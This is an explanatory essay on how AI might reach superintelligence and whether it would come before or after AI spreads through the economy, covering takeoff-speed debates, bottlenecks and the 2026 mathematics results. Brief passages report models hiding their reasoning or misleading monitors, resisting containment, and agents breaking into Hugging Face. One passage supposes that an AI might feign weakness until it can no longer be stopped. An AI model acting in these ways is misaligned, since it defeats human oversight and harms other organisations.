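The order of the work might limit progress, because extra copies don't help when each discovery builds on the last. To finish in a tenth of the time, the AIs would then have to work about ten times as fast as the experts, without waiting for experiments. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. On this view, the second and third stages merge, because enough fast, expert-level AIs working together across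 the world's hardware would already be superintelligent without further amplification.

To form a superintelligence, the AIs have to match experts, because 300 million people of median ability wouldn't do better at theoretical physics than 50,000 physicists. They also have to work together. If they work for thousands of competing firms, the world has a much larger economy but no single system that outperforms a large organisation.

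If superintelligence means a mind that can do what no number of experts could, the AIs still have to produce such a mind, however well they cooperate. Hutter supports this view in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, arguing that if extra computing power only adds more minds, each mind's intelligence stays bounded. The society of minds may invent things faster, and it might count as a super-organism, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But it isn't obvious how far this scales, and Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

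Phil Goetz, a reader of *Superintelligence 5*, makes a similar point from history. Using four lists of major advances, he found that advances per scientist fell 1,000- to 10,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. Goetz blames limited attention, because scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment was much harder than the last, and doubted that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. AIs have a large advantage if attention is the problem, because today's models can take in several books in seconds, but they will have the same trouble as people if the easy discoveries are gone.

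A reader of *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the series, thinks the first and third stages may also merge, because machines already have other advantages over people, and one whose thinking reached human quality would be superintelligent immediately. This is plausible if the machine needs little computing power. But if matching one expert takes a whole data centre, the first such system will not run fast or in many copies.

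### Four routes upward

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. They can happen at the same time and help one another.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute, larger models and more data | Whether greater scale keeps bringing new abilities |
| New methods | Researchers replace today's way of building AI | Nobody can predict the methods or what they would need |
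| Groups | AIs form organisations or markets that can do more than their members | How a group's intelligence grows with its size |
| Self-improvement | AI does the research that improves AI | Whether progress explodes, fades or does something in between |

Scaling is the only route to superintelligence with a long record to extrapolate from. A group of AIs would most naturally become a collective superintelligence, and new methods seem the most likely source of better thinking.

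Self-improvement can work in three ways, which Genewein and colleagues compare to human evolution. AI can rewrite its own code and hardware designs, its equivalent of genes. It can produce proofs, tools and other data that later AIs learn from, as people learn from textbooks. AlphaZero mastered chess by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. Finally, AIs can specialise and use the resources they save to support more specialists. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every physics book. People have relied mostly on culture and specialisation because their genes change slowly, but an AI can change its code in seconds.

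### Seven possible bottlenecks

The revised DeepMind paper lists seven things that could slow or stop progress:

- Data: high-quality text may run out later this decade, although AI can generate new data through simulations and practice.
- Money and hardware: even with enough chips, moving data between them can take up more and more of the time.
- Today's training methods: faults such as confident false statements may turn out to be built into how developers train models, although newer models have fewer of them.
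- Harder research: keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work.
- The abstraction barrier: AI that learns from human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts.
- The evaluation problem: nobody knows how to measure general intelligence far above the human level.
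- Deliberate slowdown: accidents or public opposition could lead governments to restrict AI, although economic and military rivalry pushes them the other way.

Genewein and colleagues treat the strength of each barrier as an open question. The abstraction barrier could most directly limit quality superintelligence. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models but with only the science known before Newton. Without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, the model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If today's models are limited in the same way, a single AI might never get beyond human concepts, but a large group of AIs might still outperform any human organisation.

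The thought experiment is a weaker objection than it seems, because no person with a pre-Newtonian education would have arrived at general relativity either. The theory took a whole society more than two centuries of experiments and argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the fairer test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could produce the theory. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

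Superintelligence is hard to recognise because it is hard to evaluate. People can mark an AI's answers while it is below expert level. Above that level, somebody would have to hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a comparison, and repeat this for every kind of task. Games avoid the problem because programs can play one another, so there is always a harder opponent. Skill at running a country can't be tested this way because nobody can stage thousands of quick contests in it.

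### A theoretical upper limit

One way to think about machines far above human level is to start from the best possible one. In the 2000s, Hutter developed a mathematical description of such an agent, called AIXI. It has to act in a world whose rules it doesn't know, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes.
2. It gives simpler programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.
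3. It rules out programs that conflict with what it has seen.
4. It predicts the results of each possible plan under all the remaining programs, and chooses the action with the highest average long-run reward.

Suppose AIXI's input so far is the digits 01 repeated ten times. The program "repeat 01 forever" fits this input, and so does "repeat 01 ten times, then print zeros". If the second program is ten bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the first one's weight. AIXI therefore assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing and a small probability to the switch to zeros.

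No agent can beat AIXI on the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's weighted average performance over all tasks that a computer could run, though a specialist might do better at a particular task. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever finish. Programs can approximate it, but the simplest methods need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each small improvement.

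Genewein and colleagues see some resemblance between AIXI and current AI. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text and then add planning and decision-making, and these two steps roughly correspond to AIXI's two parts. This is some reason to think that today's approach could lead to much more capable AI, but Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

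Whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. Every agent's score lies between 0 and 1, so AIXI's existence seems to rule out an endless explosion on that scale. Hutter compares this to noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. But if a score I is converted to 1 ÷ (1 − I), the result is 10 at a score of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for a simple game, but adds that a tiny lead could be decisive between rivals, as it is in a sprint.

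AIXI shows that intelligence has a limit, but not how far that limit is above the human level. A very distant limit would also matter little. Hutter doubts that people are close to it but can't rule it out.

### Whether more intelligence keeps paying

Some problems are so hard that more computing power barely helps. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 61 quadrillion routes. If a computer can check them all in a day, it would have to be over 200,000 times faster to check every route for 24 cities in the same time. Even a computer a million times faster couldn't do it for 25 cities.

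But better methods have found the shortest route through more than 85,000 points, and finding a nearly shortest route is much easier. Similarly, no foreseeable computer could play provably perfect chess, yet programs easily beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can infer little about what a superintelligence could do in practice from a proof that a problem is hard. A hard problem would matter only if it also had no good approximate solution, and often the only way to find that out is to try.

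Missing information is a harder limit to overcome. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only 20 days, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

Experiments also take time. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years needs at least a five-year trial, unless researchers find an earlier sign that it works. An AI could still choose better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds. If an AI raised this to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs, though each would take as long as before. More intelligence may therefore suddenly increase the number of discoveries without shortening the time each one takes.

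### Minds and their tools

In the essay *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding objects that thinking power isn't the same as the ability to achieve goals. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People could then improve their machines more quickly, but many engines and generators already reach 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can't double more than once or twice.

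In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. The question is therefore whether the whole economy can grow explosively, since new tools come from a vast collection of existing ones. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argued that a single project would struggle to outgrow everyone else, because ability comes from many pieces of knowledge and technology spread across the economy.

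Vinding also borrows an example from Naam. Intel uses computers to design chips, which make its computers better at designing the next ones. Its teams of people and machines can do things that no individual could, so in that sense Intel is already a superintelligence that improves itself, but its growth still slowed.

The Intel example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to explode, but Intel's tools improved while its engineers stayed about as intelligent as before. An AI company could improve the engineers too. Limits on how much work we can get from each unit of fuel also restrict economic growth less than they seem to, because a better program can do far more with the same electricity, and people can build more power stations.

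Vinding's best evidence is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slightly declined, so more computation clearly isn't enough on its own to speed up economic growth. But for most of that time, computers could do only narrow tasks, and people had to do everything else. The record is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly all cognitive work.

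Forecasts based on the whole economy aren't necessarily cautious either. *Can Intelligence Explode?* cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of that kind could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. Two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that economic growth can change drastically.

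### A faster world seen from inside

Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence suggests that a group could speed up without its members seeing faster progress. Suppose a simulated research institute runs a thousand times faster than the outside world, so its members do a thousand years of work in one ordinary year. If their minds, computers and surroundings all speed up together, progress seems to them to continue at its usual pace, and the only difference they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down.

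They would notice as soon as they needed something from outside. A week-long laboratory test would seem to them to take about 19 years. Hutter also considers what happens when a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't. The mind has longer to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but it gets no new information in that time. There may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about the same facts.

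Hutter's puzzle is a good reason not to equate speed with intelligence, but a less convincing reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would be visible. The puzzle works best for a closed virtual world, whereas AI companies want drugs, designs and proofs that people outside can use.

### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of AI doing what large numbers of experts could not. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a simple estimate. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of code, with no paper explaining it. The code was written in Lean, a language in which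 a computer checks every step. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines.

There have been many other successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 300 over six months, so 32 in 100 is roughly 90 times the usual pace. This comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems.

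Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some changed only because someone found or verified an older solution. The most-discussed problems in mathematics are much less likely to have an older solution that was overlooked or never verified.

Successes are also weak evidence of how often AI fails. In August, OpenAI estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried, and noted that it had failed on the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Even if only 1% of attempts worked and each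 failure cost as much as a success, a solution would cost about $20,000. The list of failures was out of date within three months.

The Riemann proof is a superhuman result on one task, by the standard of outperforming a whole field of experts, although a person helped to achieve it. Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then looking for a way to combine two ideas. Alpöge says Claude supplied a key step near the end. Which form of superintelligence the result resembles is less clear. Claude may have had an idea that people would never have had, or it may have tried ordinary ideas much faster and more persistently than they could.

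The results also don't show whether AI can create new concepts. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and creating a new way of thinking. They place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two groups. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can introduce important new ideas, but it answers a question people had already posed, using existing rules of proof. Inventing general relativity also required changing the question.

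### Why other fields may be different

Mathematics is special because a computer can check proofs. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and the computer can pick it out. Suppose instead that a government asks the same AI for a plan to end a recession, and 1% of its plans would work. Three hundred attempts would produce about three good plans and 297 bad ones, and nobody would know which ones were good.

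These checks also make reinforcement learning possible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems selected so that a computer program can test any proposed answer. Very few questions in business, politics or history have answers that a program can test.

Many fields lie in between. Engineers can simulate a chip before anyone makes it, while biologists can test a molecule in the laboratory but may need years to find out what it does in patients. AI may become superhuman first where checks are fast and cheap, and much later where they are slow. Skills learned in mathematics could carry over to other fields, since careful reasoning is useful almost everywhere, but the proofs don't show how well they would transfer. A system could therefore outperform every living mathematician and still fall short of both Bostrom's definition and DeepMind's.

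## Whether worldwide spread or superintelligence comes first

In the three-stage picture, AI spreads across the world before superintelligence arrives. Many people who study AI expect a different order. The disagreement is partly about what "spread" means. Nearly a billion people of working age already use generative AI, so in one sense it has spread. The order matters much more if spread means that AI does a large share of the world's ordinary work, which is how the table uses the word.

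Hanson and Christiano are the best-known defenders of the view that human-level AI will spread across the world before superintelligence arrives. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made an economic case for this view when they were researchers at Epoch AI. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that superintelligence will come first.

| Order | Who expects it | What we would see first |
|---|---|---|
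| Spread, then superintelligence | Hanson, Hall, Christiano, Erdil and Barnett | Fast economic growth and waves of job losses, while people still do much of the research |
| Superintelligence, then spread | Yudkowsky, Aschenbrenner | Very fast progress inside a few AI companies, while most workplaces barely change |
| Both together | Davidson | AI learns to do research and ordinary jobs within a few years of each other |
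| Spread without superintelligence | Narayanan and Kapoor come closest | Decades of rising use, with people still directing the work |

According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. This forecast is about what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so superintelligence would still come first if employers took ten years to adopt AI.

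AI could also spread without superintelligence if the best AI stopped improving but kept getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues think this alone would make a lot of cognitive work cheap.

### Hanson's case for gradual change

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this question in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability.) Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another quickly for a while, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially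 changed the growth of the world economy.

The closest real example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks this is because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

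Yudkowsky replies that the key factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. A computer mouse might save an engineer a few minutes a day, but the engineer still has to invent the next tool, whereas an AI that designs a better AI has improved the inventor. He therefore compares AI to the first human brains, which did let one species take over the world.

Engelbart's story is a good reason to doubt that a few clever tools could set off an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker evidence about tools that do the inventing themselves. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could also produce many of the thousands of small insights itself, though not the ones that come from watching customers use its products.

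Hanson also argues, as quoted in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that a small project could become much better at learning in general only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference. Language models are evidence against his argument, because a single design and a similar training process have produced systems that translate, write code and prove theorems. But those models also learned from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that progress depends on a large community.

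Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of scanned human brains, which now looks unlikely, but his economic model doesn't depend on that assumption. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, and wages rise because the remaining workers become more productive. Later, machines do most jobs and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. If this is right, a period of rising wages could be an early stage of machines taking over human work.

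### Hall's case for trading

Hall looks at the question from the AI's side in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, an essay from 2009. The argument is that a human-level AI would gain more by getting a job than by working on its own code:

1. About 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers, and about 1% of those work in fields related to cognitive science. That makes roughly 30,000 people.
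2. Suppose that together they improve AI as fast as computer chips were improving at the time, or about 60% a year.
3. An AI that equals one of these researchers does one 30,000th of that work. By its own efforts, it would improve by about 0.002% a year and take some 35,000 years to double its ability.
4. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.
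5. Getting better at research doesn't change this, because the companies that sell hardware and software are getting better too.

Hall adds that many stories of overnight self-improvement are circular, because they seem to give the AI superhuman abilities at the start.

The argument works for a single AI, but a laboratory can run many. Even the cautious version of the earlier example left OpenAI with 800,000 AI workers for its own research, 27 times the size of Hall's whole research field. A company with that many capable researchers can't buy better research from outside, because most researchers already work for it.

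Hall considered a case with 30,000 copies, in which everyone in the field resigns and uses their salaries to rent computers for AIs. Falling hardware prices and better software would make the copies equivalent to about 5 billion people in ten years, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Hall called this an upper bound, but better hardware and algorithms already multiply the number of copies a fixed budget can run by about 4.5 each year, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures.

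Another of Hall's observations is out of date. He wrote that if automatic programming were easy for AI, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their work. They had no such assistants in 2009, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic.

Trade still matters, because AI companies sell their models to customers and buy chips from Nvidia instead of building their own factories. They also use some of those chips to improve their models. Hall's advice is therefore right about hardware and probably wrong about research.

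### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the best version. He therefore expects somebody to build slightly worse AI before anyone builds incredibly intelligent AI, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

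Whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on how quickly AI's output grows. Suppose this output simply adds to what people produce, and human output grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, a case that *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also considers, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. By then, world output has more than doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. By then, world output has risen by 26% over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast, even though AI's output grew at a steady rate.

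History mostly supports Christiano. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, sometime in the 6,000 years before that. Economic estimates for those times are very rough. But farming and the first cities were spreading then, so the exceptions may have come during the kind of change AI is supposed to bring.

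### The economic case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn most of their money from automating ordinary work rather than research. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, even when publicly funded research is included. About half came from more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

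Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, just one of which is among the five most important. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most other jobs too. They therefore expect several waves of automation to change labour markets and public opinion before AI brings explosive growth.

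In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them nevertheless says that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain. Erdil is more sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu call it implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two.

The figures are strong evidence about where most of AI's value will come from, but weaker evidence about what happens first. Ordinary work could be worth 20 times as much as research and still be automated later, because a company that automates its own research gets better products to sell to everyone else. The medical example is also weak evidence about AI research, which involves no tissue samples. Companies often fail to profit from their discoveries because rivals copy them, but an AI company can use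 a discovery in its own next model before anyone else knows about it.

Their better argument about AI research is that adding researchers may not make up for a shortage of experiments, which need chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, more researchers can always make up for missing experiments, although it may take a great many. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and equipment is about 0.7. If the elasticity between researchers and experiments were the same, and both mattered equally at the start, even an unlimited number of researchers could make research only about five times as productive. A software explosion would soon stop, and companies would have to wait for more chips.

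Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the matter, since a twofold gain is possible even if the limit is fivefold.

### The case for superintelligence first

Yudkowsky expects human-like AI to become superintelligent within somewhere between a few hours and a few years, as researchers give it more compute and it contributes new abilities of its own. The blog post about his debate with Christiano includes several reasons why the economy might not change much beforehand:

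- Steady progress can have sudden effects. Suppose that an AI's "effective IQ" triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. When it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely.
- Some inventions have no useful weaker version. Nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb the year before the first one.
- Ordinary uses need permission. Governments have to approve driverless cars, for example, and Yudkowsky has said that an AI catastrophe could come before these cars go on general sale.
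- A superhuman AI might pretend to be less capable than it is until people can no longer stop it.

Christiano isn't persuaded by Yudkowsky's comparison of people with chimpanzees, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology and so left easy improvements unmade. The blog post compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are looking for every improvement that makes their products more useful, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unmade.

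Christiano also argues that before AI becomes great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre stage might last only a month, or an hour. Christiano has been closer to the truth here. By the autumn of 2026, AI had been writing most of Anthropic's code for months, and no explosion had followed. But Yudkowsky was right that the rest of the economy could lag far behind. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. AI can therefore improve gradually, as Christiano expected, and still become superintelligent before it has transformed most people's work.

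Salamon (2011), writing for the institute where Yudkowsky worked, thought that a large population of sped-up AIs could go through cycles of self-improvement rapidly. Chan and colleagues argue more practically that AI research is digital and easy to measure, and that a company can put a better model to work on it almost immediately, whereas other employers have to buy the model, test it and change how they work. Once AI research is fully automated, efficiency improvements at the present pace would expand its workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

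They extrapolate recent trends to suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's latest figures give a similar date. A time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would pass 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in June 2028. METR measures success on tidy tasks, so AI may take longer to become able to do real projects. But very few people expect AI to be doing most of the world's ordinary work by mid-2028.

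But automated AI research doesn't guarantee superintelligence. Chan and colleagues say that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. That would give the rest of the economy time to catch up.

### Forethought's three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three ways in which AI might change the world:

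- In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI speeds up growth and research in many fields, though research still needs people. Society gets practice with AI agents of roughly human level, while large numbers of people lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later.
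- If "epistemics" come first, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This could help them see what is coming, or it could mislead them on a huge scale.

The turbocharged economy is closest to the three-stage picture. Forethought thinks that planners pay too much attention to the silent explosion, partly because it is easier to imagine than a world that has already changed. It gives three reasons to expect large changes beforehand: today's AI already seems nearly good enough to cause them, technology rarely advances in big jumps, and people can adopt a product quickly once it works well enough.

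These are good reasons to expect some large changes before superintelligence, but not necessarily an economic transformation. In the year since Forethought published the comparison, AI has changed work at AI companies far more than at most other businesses. It is harder to judge whether AI will transform how people form beliefs and make decisions first. Somebody who asks an AI for advice still has a job and makes the decision, so this kind of change could be large without appearing in employment or output figures.

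Forethought also suggests that people could influence the order. For example, governments and donors could help develop forecasting and negotiation tools sooner, so that they are ready before superintelligence.

### What the evidence of late 2026 supports

Customers can no longer use the best AI models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

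Companies always have some unreleased models, because testing takes time, but a company that kept using its best model without ever planning to sell it would be new. The sources are anonymous, and many are worried about safety, so they may not be typical. But the companies' public statements fit the account. OpenAI says it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic says it may hold back even when this is costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the public has seen some of what such models can do.

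If companies keep their best models to themselves and use them for research, superintelligence becomes more likely to arrive before AI has spread worldwide. If they stop training stronger models but keep selling the present ones, AI will keep spreading, but the best models won't improve. Mills adds that the companies' internal models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field, so they aren't superintelligent.

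AI is taking over work faster at Anthropic than in American businesses generally, which is also evidence that superintelligence will come first. By August, AI did about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, whereas fewer than 2% of American businesses had handed it even one employee's task by the previous winter. The figures measure different things, and Anthropic is an unusual company, but the gap is very large.

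The best evidence that worldwide spread will come before superintelligence is that someone has to pay for the chips. The largest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion a year, about 0.6% of world output. Customers and investors can pay that much while AI does only a tiny share of the world's work. But if spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 9% of world output after three years and more than half after five. Investors would be very unlikely to pay for that unless AI were already earning enormous sums throughout the economy.

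The order may therefore depend on how much more hardware superintelligence needs. If the chips of the next two or three years are enough, superintelligence will probably come before AI does most ordinary work. If it takes five more years of hardware growth at the present rate, AI will have to spread widely first. Current evidence favours superintelligence coming first if it arrives this decade, but doesn't show that it will arrive that soon.

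### What the order changes

Superintelligence would come with less warning if it came first. AI companies use new systems internally before anyone else sees them, and Chan and colleagues say that companies could largely automate their research without outsiders knowing. They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does. If AI spread first, people would notice without such reports, because millions would have lost their jobs. Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to change profoundly by then, so it would be a mistake to plan as if voters will still think as they do now.

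Warning is especially valuable where defences take longer to build than weapons. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. A society that had already used AI to expand its vaccine factories would be much better prepared than one that first faced such a virus during an intelligence explosion.

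The order also affects how many people have a say. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that this may matter more than how long takeoff lasts. If a few developers control the first superintelligence, the best way to influence the outcome is through those developers or the governments that control them. If AI spreads first, laws, markets and competition between countries will matter more, and many people could affect the outcome without anyone being in charge of it.

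It isn't obvious which order is safer. If powerful AI has more owners, more of them might misuse it, but a single owner might face no effective opposition. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But according to the essay, an AI monopoly could last longer, because AI would make surveillance and control much easier than they were in the 1940s.

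At present, rivals can catch up quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. If an intelligence explosion made the leader progress ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The gap would be larger if the leader kept its best model secret.

Finally, the order affects how much people can learn from mistakes. If weaker AI spreads first, hospitals, banks and courts will discover many of its faults while people can still correct them. They can also work out who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but not clearly safer in every respect, because society would already be changing enormously when superhuman AI arrived.

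Lessons from catching a weak AI cheating may not carry over to a stronger one, which may be much better at hiding it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. According to the same report, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it.

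Companies can also learn from mistakes without releasing a system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and other developers got a detailed warning from the investigations that followed. But the agents had already reached another company's private information, and outsiders could learn from the incident only because OpenAI and Hugging Face made it public.

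## The argument as a chain of premises

People who argue about whether worldwide spread or superintelligence comes first usually take it for granted that superintelligence will come eventually. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to establish this step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
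- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. The term can't cover everything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make the argument true by definition.

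Chalmers defends premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could one day simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Few people would now think he expected it too soon.

### Methods that can be extended

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't decide to have a genius. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. AI companies have been doing this for years with steadily better results,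 so premise 2 looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) nevertheless offered a proof that it fails. His theorem, stated informally, is that there are no extendible methods unless P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that a computer can quickly find an answer to any problem whose answers it can quickly check.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agree that P probably doesn't equal NP, but deny that this matters. McDermott's proof requires each improved program to solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion only requires programs that greatly outperform people, who can't solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this reply. The reply doesn't answer McDermott's other complaint, that Chalmers never showed that existing methods extend far enough.

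In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that premise 2 needs only a small extension, enough to get past the most intelligent human. After that, the AIs would find new methods of their own. Premise 3 concerns whether they would keep finding them.

### Whether each step is as large as the last

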